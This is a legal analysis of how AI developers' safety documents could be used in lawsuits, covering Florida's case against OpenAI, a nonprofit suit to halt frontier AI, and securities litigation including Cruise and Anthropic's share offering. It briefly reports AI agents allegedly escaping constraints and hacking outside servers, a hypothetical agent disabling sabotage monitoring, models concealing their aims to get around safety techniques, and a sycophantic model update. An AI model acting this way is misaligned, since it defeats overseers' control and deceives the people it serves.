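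If a developer strengthens its safeguards after an injury, Federal Rule 407 and California's section 1151 stop the plaintiff from using the change to prove negligence. Without these rules, a company might leave a danger in place for fear of seeming to admit fault. The plaintiff can still use the change for other purposes, such as showing that a safeguard was feasible if the company denies that it was.

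In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's supreme court held that the state's version of the rule, section 1151, does not apply to strict liability claims, which depend on whether a product was defective, not on whether its maker was careless. The federal rule covers both strict liability and negligence claims, so a jury in a San Francisco state court might hear about a new safeguard that a federal judge would keep out.

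The rule also covers only the repair itself, and courts often admit a company's findings about what went wrong. OpenAI could argue that its move to longer test conversations was a later improvement. Raine's parents could reply that the 73.5% score is a finding about the old model, which is probably the stronger argument.

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice. It does not protect published documents, or the facts behind a private one, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). A developer therefore cannot hide a bad test result by sending it to its general counsel. Drafts and comments it exchanges with counsel are more likely to be protected.

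Florida's complaint alleges that in 2023 Altman told OpenAI's president that a new model did not need a safety review, citing the advice of counsel. When someone asked the general counsel about this, he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". Florida took the exchange from *The New Yorker*, and OpenAI could still argue at trial that the exchange is privileged.

### Florida's case against OpenAI

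Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier filed that complaint on 1 June 2026 in Highlands County, against five OpenAI entities and Altman. Four of its ten counts rely on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and the others allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The alleged harms include suicides, two murderous attacks in Florida, invented legal citations, bad tax advice and weakened critical thinking. Most of the facts in the complaint come from news reports, academic studies and other people's lawsuits.

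OpenAI's documents matter most where Florida has to show what the company knew. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI warned that the model, given unsafe input, might produce "advice on committing crimes". Florida cites this warning to argue that OpenAI had known of the danger for years. This argument could lead to large penalties, because the state can collect up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer law, and a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

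The same sentence also helps OpenAI, because a published warning is evidence that the company did not hide the danger. Florida responds that ordinary users saw a different message. OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", and the state says its advertisements did not mention that the chatbot could be wrong. A technical report that few customers read would do little to correct that impression.

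Florida uses the Preparedness Framework to argue that OpenAI neglected its own procedures. The state alleges that the framework called for highly qualified experts and outside auditors to evaluate high-risk systems extensively. According to the complaint, OpenAI instead tested GPT-4o for one week so that it could launch the model the day before a Google release, and its preparedness team later admitted that the process had been "squeezed". SB 53 now lets California's Attorney General bring a similar claim, but Florida is suing under general law over events in 2024.

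The rushed schedule is evidence of general carelessness, but it does not show that following the Preparedness Framework would have saved anyone. The framework at the time covered cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI could have spent months on those tests without discovering how GPT-4o would respond to a suicidal teenager over hundreds of messages.

Florida reads too much into a third document, an OpenAI blog post of 29 April 2025. In it, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". The state applies this to the version that Raine and several others had used. But OpenAI was writing about an update that it had released on 25 April and withdrawn within days, and Raine had died two weeks before the release. The post may support a broader claim that OpenAI's training methods could make a model too agreeable, but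 it cannot show that the faulty update harmed him. OpenAI's lawyers could use the post itself to make this point.

Florida argues that its courts have jurisdiction over the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent, partly because the foundation publishes the Model Spec, the document that governs ChatGPT in the state.

On 28 September the state went much further and asked the judge to bar OpenAI and Altman from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Sutton (2026) reported in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* that the state based the request on incidents in which OpenAI's systems had escaped their constraints, hacked outside servers and entered government websites, sometimes without the company's knowledge.

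OpenAI then said that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Part of what Florida wanted had therefore happened without a ruling.

The order of events does not show that the motion caused that pause, so the pause does not establish that lawsuits work as a tool for delay. OpenAI was also dealing with the Hugging Face break-in, a letter from 15 attorneys general and a California investigation. If the motion did contribute, the pressure came from real incidents rather than a flaw in the company's paperwork.

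Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

### Borrowing one law to enforce another

One of Florida's counts uses a legal approach that could matter for SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI collected data from children under 13 without the notice and parental consent that the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires. It relies on a clause in Florida's consumer law that treats a breach of certain other laws as an unfair practice, and expressly does not sue under the federal Act.

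California's Unfair Competition Law goes further, because a breach of almost any other law can count as an "unlawful" business practice. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court explained that the law "borrows" violations of other laws and makes them independently actionable. The plaintiff proves the breach and asks for the Unfair Competition Law's remedies.

The borrowed law does not have to allow private suits. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the same court let a private company sue a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to minors, even though the ban was a criminal statute.

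It is unsettled whether a private plaintiff could borrow SB 53 in this way, but the statute's wording gives the plaintiff a fairly good argument. SB 53 reserves only its civil penalty for the Attorney General, and it preserves remedies under other laws. California's legislature has also explicitly forbidden borrowing in another statute. The state's consumer privacy act says that nobody may use it as the basis for a private suit under any other law, and SB 53 has no such provision.

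A developer would reply that the legislature chose a single public enforcer and that private suits would defeat that choice. It could cite *Cel-Tech* itself, under which a plaintiff cannot use the Unfair Competition Law to attack conduct the legislature has clearly permitted or to bring a claim it has clearly barred. SB 53's silence probably does not meet that standard, so the developer would be relying on an implication.

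Even a successful private plaintiff would not get much. Under *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), private parties can win an injunction or the return of money the defendant took from them, but not damages. A judge might order OpenAI to publish the risk tiers missing from its 2026 system cards, but it is hard to see what money a customer lost because of the omission. The plaintiff's lawyers might recover their fees under a separate statute for suits that benefit the public, and for some firms that would be the main reason to sue.

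Lawyers in California have already misused this law on a large scale. Until 2004, anyone could sue under it on behalf of the public without having lost anything. In 2002 and 2003 the Trevor Law Group, a small Beverly Hills firm, targeted thousands of small businesses, many of them car repair shops it had found on a state website listing regulatory violations. It demanded settlements that cost less than a defence. The firm's lawyers gave up their licences while facing discipline, and in November 2004 voters passed Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property.

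This closely resembles what critics of AI documentation fear, including the use of a public record to choose targets. It differs in two important ways. A repair shop could not afford to fight, but a developer with more than $500 million in revenue can. Proposition 64 also now stops a plaintiff from suing if they have only read a system card and noticed a gap in it.

### The nonprofits' suit to stop frontier development

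On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the Unfair Competition Law in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the online safety group Heat Initiative, and the Alliance for Secure AI. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, leads their legal team.

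Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with OpenAI's escaped agents and soon concludes that "Defendants must be stopped." The plaintiffs argue that the companies expect their products to become catastrophically dangerous, do not understand how those products work, and have no reliable way to control them.

They challenge five practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a blog post about the filing:

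- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively;
- building AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence;
- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
- deploying models that break into other people's computers;
- deploying models that their developers may lose control of.

No California statute bans the first two outright, so the plaintiffs argue that the companies' conduct is illegal as a public nuisance. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes the alleged violations as endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems, which closely matches the definition of a nuisance in California's Civil Code. If a court agreed that frontier development was a nuisance, it could also treat it as an unlawful business practice.

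The nonprofits try to satisfy Proposition 64 by saying they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with threats from the companies' models. They do not claim that a model injured them directly.

ABC News reported that the order the plaintiffs want would stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. But according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the order would cover more capable systems and would also stop AI from autonomously conducting or directing research into them. Under EconoTimes' description, the companies could probably keep selling products that are no more capable than today's.

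Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. By mid-November, no defendant had filed a response and no judge had ruled. Defendants in California civil cases normally have 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint, so no response was due before mid-December.

The complaint's first fifteen footnotes show what kind of evidence its opening relies on.

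| Source | Footnotes | What the nonprofits take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Document that a law required | 1 | Anthropic's share-offering document, on harm that insurers might be unable to cover |
| Voluntary publication by a company or its leader | 2 | OpenAI's definition of an agent; a 2015 blog post by Altman on the threat from superhuman machine intelligence |
| Outside publication relaying leaders' remarks or company research | 8 | Warnings from Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk; a Google DeepMind paper on severe harms |
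| News report of an incident | 4 | Attempted or successful intrusions, and a false report to the Philadelphia police |

Securities law required one of the fifteen sources, and no law required the others. None is a framework or transparency report under a frontier AI law, so the plaintiffs could have written the same opening if California had never passed SB 53.

Mandated documents could still have improved the nonprofits' case. Altman's remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" dates from 2015, before OpenAI existed. If the nonprofits offered it to prove that AI is dangerous, OpenAI could object that Altman was not yet speaking for the company. The remark is easier to use in Florida, where Altman himself is a defendant. Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, and neither man was describing a current product.

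A system card is recent, describes a particular model, and clearly comes from the company. A judge would learn much more about present danger from OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra as "critical" for cybersecurity, for example, than from an executive's old prediction. The mandate has so far contributed little to this kind of lawsuit, but its contribution could be substantial once lawyers start reading the cards more closely.

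### Causation, standing and the reach of an injunction

A document may prove that a company knew about a type of danger without proving that the danger caused a particular injury. OpenAI relies on this distinction in a federal suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI's 2023 warning about criminal advice does not rebut that argument, because the warning was not about this user.

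Plaintiffs try to use chat logs to connect the general risk in a safety document to one person's death. In the Florida State case, a victim's widow alleges that the gunman asked ChatGPT how many deaths would attract national attention and when the student union was busiest. In *Raine*, the parents have months of messages. Injury suits depend on such logs more than on any system card because the logs provide that connection.

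A state can avoid part of the problem of proving causation. Florida's deception count depends on whether a practice was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and the state can seek the penalty without proving how a particular person died. The negligence and product-defect counts still require proof of causation, so the safety documents may be most useful to Florida on the deception count.

The nonprofits have a different difficulty, because the catastrophe they fear has not happened. Courts can act against a threatened nuisance, but they want evidence that the threat is real. The hacking incidents provide some, but every incident whose target the nonprofits name in their opening paragraphs involved OpenAI or Anthropic. To stop Google, Meta and SpaceX as well, they will need evidence about those companies' systems, and an executive's general worry about AI is a weak substitute. Framework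 thresholds and test results would be obvious places to look for that evidence.

Organisations can establish standing more easily in state court than in federal court. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), California's supreme court held that an organisation can meet the lost-money requirement by diverting staff time to counter a threat to its mission, as long as that work is separate from the lawsuit. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a group cannot create federal standing just by spending money to oppose the defendant's actions.

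The California rule still requires an organisation to prove that the new models diverted it from other work. An organisation that already campaigns on AI safety will have trouble showing this. A children's safety group that dropped another project would have a stronger claim. The suit can continue if one of the four succeeds.

The hardest obstacle is getting a court to order a halt to frontier AI development. California judges sometimes decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law when a case would require them to set complex economic policy, as an appeals court did over health-care financing in *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), and a halt would be a larger policy choice than that one. The companies can also argue that California has already legislated on catastrophic risk in SB 53, which was plainly written on the assumption that development would continue.

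The nonprofits reply that other industries are not allowed to treat their own unsafe products as inevitable. They can also point out that SB 53 preserves other legal duties, so complying with it does not entitle a company to create a nuisance. Some of the companies' own leaders have supported slowing down, which makes it harder for the companies to argue that any delay would be intolerable.

California precedent gives the nuisance theory some support. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held three companies responsible for promoting lead paint for home interiors despite knowing it was dangerous, and historical records were central to proving that knowledge. But the remedy was money to clean up old houses. Lead house paint had been illegal for decades, so the judges did not have to shut down a working industry.

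An order would also have to tell the companies exactly what they may not do. "More capable" has no single measure, since a model can improve at mathematics while remaining equally bad at cyberattacks. A judge who wanted a workable limit might use the thresholds in the developers' own frameworks, a use that SB 53's drafters probably did not have in mind. The outside guardrails Florida requested would be easier to supervise, because the judge would not have to decide how capable a model may be.

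Bot Mutiny notes a separate lawsuit, reported by CBS News, that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. If the companies paused together to satisfy the nonprofits, they might strengthen that plaintiff's case.

None of this makes the nonprofits' suit a misuse of safety documents. The nonprofits are not seeking damages, their filing does not stop anyone from training a model, and its opening barely uses mandated documents. They would gain leverage if a judge rejected the companies' first attempt to end the case, because lawyers could then seek internal safety records from five leading developers at once. The companies would then have reason to negotiate even if they still expected to win.

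## What securities disclosure shows about lawsuits built on filings

Companies that sell shares to the American public have had to disclose their risks for decades, and shareholders have sued over those disclosures for almost as long. Securities law therefore has a much longer record than AI law. That record includes one type of lawsuit that was mostly nuisance, a 1995 statute meant to stop weak claims, and a recent ruling on what executives told investors about a self-driving car.

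### How a fall in the share price becomes a fraud claim

Most shareholder fraud suits rely on section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and on Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made under it. A federal judge listed the elements in a 2025 opinion, available as FindLaw's *In re: General Motors Company Securities Litigation*. Shareholders have to show that:

- the company made a false or misleading statement about something material to a reasonable investor;
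- the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it (lawyers call this scienter);
- the statement had a connection with the purchase or sale of a security;
- the shareholders relied on it;
- they lost money;
- the falsehood caused the loss.

Few people could prove that they read a particular filing before they bought a share. Since *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts have presumed that buyers relied on a company's public statements if its shares trade in an efficient market, on the theory that the share price reflects those statements, including false ones. Thousands of buyers can therefore join one class action without each proving what they read.

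These suits usually start with bad news. A product fails or a regulator steps in, the share price drops, and law firms advertise for investors who lost money. The lawyers then search years of filings, earnings calls and blog posts for statements that the news seems to contradict. They sue on behalf of everyone who bought shares between the first such statement and the day the news came out. In suits filed in the first half of 2026, the median fall in share price when the news came out was 23%, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026).

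A safety incident fits this pattern well, because the company has probably spent years assuring people that its product is safe. But an accident does not prove that those assurances were false, and much of the work in these cases goes into determining whether they were.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then drove on with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

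Senior Cruise executives knew this within hours. The investors allege that the company nevertheless gave journalists a video that ended before the dragging and claimed in its talking points that the car had stopped on impact. Cruise told some regulators what had happened but withheld the full video from others. It admitted the dragging publicly on 24 October, when California suspended its permits. Two weeks later it recalled all 950 of its cars. GM's shares fell about 2.3%, 4.8% and 3% after three successive announcements, and investors sued in December in *Shamoon v. General Motors*.

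In their complaint, they challenged both the false account of the accident and what GM and Cruise had said about the technology since February 2021. Judge Shalina Kumar ruled on the companies' motions to dismiss in March 2025.

| What executives said | Could it have been false? | Evidence of intent? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cars were "fully driverless" | No | Not considered | Dismissed |
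| They ran with "the human out of the loop" | Yes | No | Dismissed |
| They had "Level 4" autonomy | Yes | Yes for two Cruise executives, no for GM's | Survived against Cruise and those two |
| They were safer than a human driver | No, because the complaint offered no comparison with human drivers | Not considered | Dismissed |
| They were ready for business without more research | Defendants objected too late | Defendants objected too late | Survived |
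| The car stopped after the collision | Yes | Yes for Cruise's chief executive | Survived against Cruise and him |

The first and third claims look almost identical, and the investors argued that they meant the same thing. Cruise used about 1.5 support workers per car, who intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles, so the investors said the cars were not "fully driverless". Kumar disagreed. GM had repeatedly explained that the phrase meant no driver in the car, which was true, and Cruise had published a safety report describing its remote operators.

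"Level 4" is one of the levels in a technical standard for automated driving. A Level 4 system must do all the driving within its operating conditions and, if something goes wrong, bring the car to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The complaint alleged that remote staff directed the cars 2–4% of the time, and that cars stalled in traffic and blocked emergency vehicles until employees fetched them. If this was true, the cars did not meet the Level 4 definition.

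AI developers use similar terms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "high" and "critical" cybersecurity ratings, so if an executive tells investors that a model is below "critical", a shareholder can compare the claim with the definition and the test results. A shareholder can't test a promise that the company takes safety seriously. Securities law therefore adds to developers' incentive under SB 53 to be vague.

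Kumar then asked what each executive knew. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, and its chief operating officer had received internal safety risk assessments and monthly figures on how often remote staff intervened, so she found it plausible that they had at least ignored signs that "Level 4" was wrong. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, chaired Cruise's board and received quarterly updates, but the complaint did not show that those updates contained the damaging facts. The "human out of the loop" claim failed for a similar reason, since nothing connected the executive who said it to the relevant data. Alston & Bird (2025) described it as a claim the court had declined to dismiss. That is right about falsity, but Kumar dismissed the claim later in the same opinion.

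The published safety report helped the companies defeat one claim, but the private assessments kept two executives in the case on another claim. Those assessments are the closest parallel in *Shamoon* to the risk assessments that frontier AI laws require.

*New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026), by three lawyers at the firm Cooley, draws a different lesson. It argues that the court compared Cruise's public account with its reports to regulators, and that incident reports under AI laws could be used the same way. The warning is sensible, but the opinion supports it less than the paper suggests. Kumar did count Cruise's withholding of the video from regulators against the company, but her main evidence of intent was a report that Cruise had commissioned from another law firm and then released. That report found that Vogt had insisted on approving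 every statement to the media and had decided with other executives to leave out the dragging.

The report to regulators mattered more in a separate criminal case, where Cruise admitted in 2024 to sending the federal road safety agency a false account of the crash and agreed to pay $500,000.

In February 2026 Kumar dismissed the last claims against GM and its executives because Cruise's people, not GM's, had made the statements about being ready for business, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors’ Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026). *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), an announcement by GM's lawyers at Paul, Weiss, gives the same reason. The rest of the case continued, and in late May the investors asked Kumar to certify a class, according to Law360's *Shamoon, et al v. General Motors Company et al*.

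By the payoff test, this lawsuit was mostly ordinary enforcement, because somebody at Cruise had decided to mislead the public about an injured woman. The investors also added some weak claims to a strong one, and the judge dismissed most of the weak ones before trial.

### How many AI suits there are, and how they end

Cornerstone Research counted 15 AI-related securities class actions in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026. It noted that the 2026 pace would nearly double the 2025 total, but the pace has been uneven. *Securities Class Action Filings 2025 Year in Review* reports 12 suits in the first half of 2025 and only four in the second.

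Most of these suits are probably not about safety. The category covers any case about a company's AI business, and eight of the latest 15 fell outside Cornerstone's AI development group. Five concerned data centres. None involved self-driving cars, unlike in earlier years.

AI suits accounted for 13% of the main filings in the first half of 2026 but 73% of the market value that defendants lost at the end of the periods in dispute, or about $385 billion. Cornerstone warns against reading that figure as damages, since a share price can fall for reasons unrelated to the alleged fraud. Four plaintiffs' firms filed 12 of the 15 suits, which suggests a specialised business but doesn't show that the cases are weak.

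The best figures on outcomes cover securities class actions of every kind. The consulting firm NERA counted 124 dismissals and 93 settlements in 2024, so more than half of the cases that ended that year were dismissed. The median settlement was about $14 million. In the first half of 2026, dismissals fell slightly while settlements rose in number and value, according to Cooley's *Securities class action trends* (2026). Juries reached verdicts in three cases during those six months, the first verdicts since 2024. Elon Musk lost one over his statements about fake accounts on Twitter, and defendants won the other two.

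Judges dismiss more than half of these suits, so many plaintiffs are filing claims that fail, but those claims end before trial. The settlements are harder to interpret. A payment of $14 million is large for a suit with only nuisance value, yet defendants have reasons to settle that have little to do with guilt. Company insurance usually covers a settlement but not a final finding of deliberate fraud, so executives who go to trial may be risking their own money.

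### What Congress did about weak suits

Before 1995, shareholders could use discovery much more freely to look for a case. Janet Cooper Alexander's *Do the Merits Matter?* (1991) examined suits over computer companies that had sold shares in 1983 and found that most settled for about a quarter of the potential damages, whether the claims looked strong or weak. Her sample was tiny, but executives gave Congress a similar account, saying that shareholders sued within days of a bad quarter and that settling cost less than opening the company's files.

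Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act in December 1995 over President Clinton's veto. The Act requires shareholders to identify each misleading statement, explain why it was misleading, and plead facts that support a "strong inference" of intent. The Supreme Court held in *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007) that this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. Kumar applied that standard to each executive in *Shamoon*.

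The Act also normally halts discovery while a motion to dismiss is pending, which matters most for nuisance value. Take the invented lawsuit from earlier, with a 2% chance of winning $10 million and a $2 million defence. Suppose the motion to dismiss costs $300,000 of that sum and ends nine such suits in ten. If the overall chance of losing stays at 2%, the company's expected cost of fighting is

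$300,000 + (0.1 × $1,700,000) + $200,000 = $670,000.

With the halt, the plaintiff can initially extract less than a third of the $2.2 million possible without it. But if the suit survives the motion, the plaintiff's chance of winning rises to 20%, and the company should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million. The rule lowers the settlement price of weak claims by making it depend almost entirely on one ruling. The state frontier AI laws contain no such halt, though a legislature could add one.

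The Act's third main protection is for predictions. A company is not liable for a forward-looking statement if it came with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the plaintiff cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. This might protect a company's claim that its next model will be safer, but it does not cover statements about present facts, such as a claim that a model has passed the company's tests.

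Two studies examined which suits the Act removed. *Do the Merits Matter More?* (Johnson, Nelson and Pritchard, 2007) found that suits filed after the Act passed were more closely linked to signs of fraud, such as a company correcting its accounts or insiders selling shares at a suspicious time. Weak suits may have disappeared, or courts may have begun to demand evidence that many defrauded investors could not get.

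Choi, Nelson and Pritchard (2009), in *The Screening Effect of the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act*, estimated which suits from before the Act lawyers would still have filed under its rules. Suits that had ended in nuisance settlements were less likely to be filed. So were suits that had won substantial settlements, especially where no corrected accounts or government investigation had pointed to fraud beforehand.

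That second group is a real drawback. The AI equivalent would be a developer that hid a bad test result so well that no accident or leak ever pointed to it. A strict pleading rule would protect that developer more reliably than it would protect one whose AI agents had already broken into someone else's servers.

### Merger suits

The clearest nuisance suits over disclosure came from mergers. When a public company agrees to be sold, it normally sends shareholders a long document about the deal before they vote. Any shareholder could claim that the document left something out, such as a detail of the bankers' valuation, and ask a judge to stop the vote until the company added it.

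Shareholders sued over about 44% of American public-company deals worth more than $100 million in 2007 and about 93% in 2014, usually with several suits per deal. It is very unlikely that more than nine in ten deals had seriously misleading filings. Most of the settlements gave shareholders no money. The company added a few paragraphs to its filing, the shareholders gave up any future claims over the deal, and their lawyers collected a fee, typically several hundred thousand dollars.

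If the added disclosures had mattered, they should have changed how shareholders voted. *Confronting the Peppercorn Settlement in Merger Litigation* (Fisch, Griffith and Solomon, 2015) looked for that effect in several hundred large mergers and did not find it.

Companies paid to settle because a delay of a few months can make a deal worth billions collapse, and because the settlement also protected them from later lawsuits. The judge had to approve each settlement, but by then both sides wanted it and nobody was in court to argue against it.

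Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, restricted disclosure-only settlements in January 2016. Shareholders had sued over Zillow's purchase of Trulia, a rival property website, for about $3.5 billion, and had settled for extra disclosures and a fee of up to $375,000 for their lawyers. In *In re Trulia*, Chancellor Andre Bouchard rejected the settlement and said the court would in future approve such settlements only if the new information was "plainly material" and the shareholders gave up only a narrow set of claims.

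Lawyers moved merger suits from Delaware to federal court. By 2017 most challenged deals drew federal suits and fewer than one in ten drew a suit in Delaware, according to Cain, Fisch, Solomon and colleagues in *The Shifting Tides of Merger Litigation* (2018). The federal suits relied on a rule against misleading shareholders before a vote. Many followed a new pattern in which the company added some disclosures, the plaintiff dropped the case and the company paid the plaintiff's lawyers a "mootness fee". No judge had to approve the payment because there was no class settlement.

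Some federal judges have objected to lawsuits that pay only the lawyers. In 2016 Judge Richard Posner rejected a settlement over a Walgreens deal and wrote that a class action of this kind is "no better than a racket". In 2019 a Chicago judge ordered lawyers who had challenged the sale of the drugmaker Akorn to return $322,500, although an appeals court later sent the case back to him.

Federal merger class actions fell from 198 in 2017 to 18 in 2021, and Cornerstone counted only four in the first half of 2026. These figures overstate the improvement because lawyers increasingly sued on behalf of individual shareholders or just sent the company a letter threatening to sue, and class action counts include neither.

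The 1995 Act did little to prevent any of this. Its main protections take effect when a judge rules on a motion to dismiss, and companies with a vote coming up paid before that happened. *Trulia* worked better, at least in Delaware, because it limited the payment. This suggests that a rule against weak suits has to apply when the plaintiff gets paid, and in every court where the plaintiff could file.

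Delaying an AI release by a few weeks, like delaying a merger, can cost far more than a lawyer's fee. But merger lawyers also had clients with the right to ask a judge to halt the shareholder vote over a missing paragraph. The state frontier AI laws give nobody a comparable right, so the merger lawyers' business model would be difficult to copy.

### Anthropic's share offering

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its Form S-1, the document a company files with the SEC before it first sells shares to the public. Its risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic warns in that section that advanced AI may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

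Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes several more specific warnings. Anthropic told investors that its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or weaken the training of later models. It also said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

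Mowshowitz (2026) did not find this candid, arguing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that Anthropic added new text on AI safety in an amended version. The company was still revising the document when it filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November.

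Anthropic has unusually strong reasons to include every warning it can think of. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue the company over a material error in the offering document without proving that anyone intended to deceive them. The 1995 Act's protection for predictions does not cover a company's first public offering, although courts have a similar, older doctrine. Plaintiffs have not yet often used section 11 against AI companies, and only one of the 15 AI suits in the first half of 2026 relied on it.

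Now imagine a developer whose shares already trade. In its confidential summary to California on the risks of internal use, it reports that its monitoring missed a third of the sabotage attempts in a test. A month later its chief executive tells investors that the monitoring "reliably catches" sabotage. An AI agent then disables the monitoring, the news gets out and the shares drop by a fifth. (The example is invented.)

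The shareholders would appear to have a good case, because the statement conflicts with the company's own test, investors would care about it, and the price fell when the truth emerged. They would still have to show that the chief executive knew about the result. It would not be enough to show that the law required a summary and that somebody at the company wrote one, just as it was not enough in *Shamoon* that Barra received regular reports. The shareholders would need to know what the summary contained and who had read it.

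Investors would also have trouble obtaining these summaries. California exempts them from its public records law, and the 1995 Act would normally block discovery until the court had ruled on the motion to dismiss. Their best hope would be a former employee, a leak, or a state lawsuit that quoted the document. The investors in *Shamoon* relied heavily on former employees.

Connecticut's law could make it easier for shareholders to prove what executives knew. Pao and colleagues point out that it requires large developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of anonymous internal reports about catastrophic risk. An executive who received a summary would find it hard to claim ignorance of its contents, although shareholders would still have to obtain a copy.

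If the chief executive had said nothing about monitoring, the claim under Rule 10b-5 would probably fail. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence does not violate the part of the rule on misleading statements unless it turns something the company did say into a half-truth. A confidential report can therefore contain worse news than a company's filings without making the company liable for fraud.

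Published documents carry less of this risk, because shareholders cannot easily say that a company hid something it had posted online. Anthropic released a 186-page public risk report in August 2026 that covered misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. If one of those dangers occurred, Anthropic could argue that investors already knew about it. The developer most exposed to a securities claim is one that tells officials more than it tells investors.

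### Warnings that fit every company

The threat of lawsuits has also led lawyers to add more risk warnings to company filings, because a warning can protect a company and rarely harms it. The SEC has tried to discourage generic warnings. Under its rules, companies should avoid listing risks that could apply to any business, or put them at the end under a separate heading.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites figures on how many S&P 500 companies told investors in their annual reports that AI was a material risk. The share rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Some of that increase must reflect real exposure, since many more companies now use AI. But cybersecurity warnings became less informative as they spread. Companies that warned about hacking used to be more likely to suffer a breach later. After the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies began to include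 the warning whether or not they were especially exposed, and the link weakened.

Allmendinger and colleagues then tested whether companies' warnings about AI matched actual harms. They collected 9,001 incidents from public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, and used AI models to sort both into 24 types of risk. They could compare the company's filings before and after the incident in 1,901 cases. In 50% of these, the company never disclosed the type of risk involved. In 44.5% it disclosed the risk both before and after the incident, and in 5.2% only afterwards.

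Companies disclosed the relevant risk type most often for technical failures, in which a system made errors, broke down or came under attack. They did so for 67% of these incidents, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. The overall share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

The matching was generous, since a company got credit for a general sentence about the right type of risk even if it did not mention the product involved. The study also left out private companies, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. But the coding was fairly reliable, as the main AI coder and a human agreed closely on a sample of 100 incidents.

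Companies had already warned about 845 of the incidents. After 45% of these, the company left its warning unchanged, and after another 44% it changed the wording without adding anything about the risk. It added details of the technology, product or harm after fewer than 3%. Legal liability evidently gets companies to mention a risk but does much less to make them explain what went wrong.

Courts limit how long a company can describe something as only a possibility. In *Smith v. Gap*, which Cornerstone summarises, investors complained that the clothing retailer had warned that it might misjudge demand when it had already done so for its plus-size range. A federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim in May 2026 because every clothing retailer constantly faces that problem. The court distinguished such "ubiquitous" risks from discrete events. A break-in by an AI agent at another company's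 servers is much closer to a discrete event, so a developer that kept warning that this "could" happen after it already had would be taking a serious legal risk.

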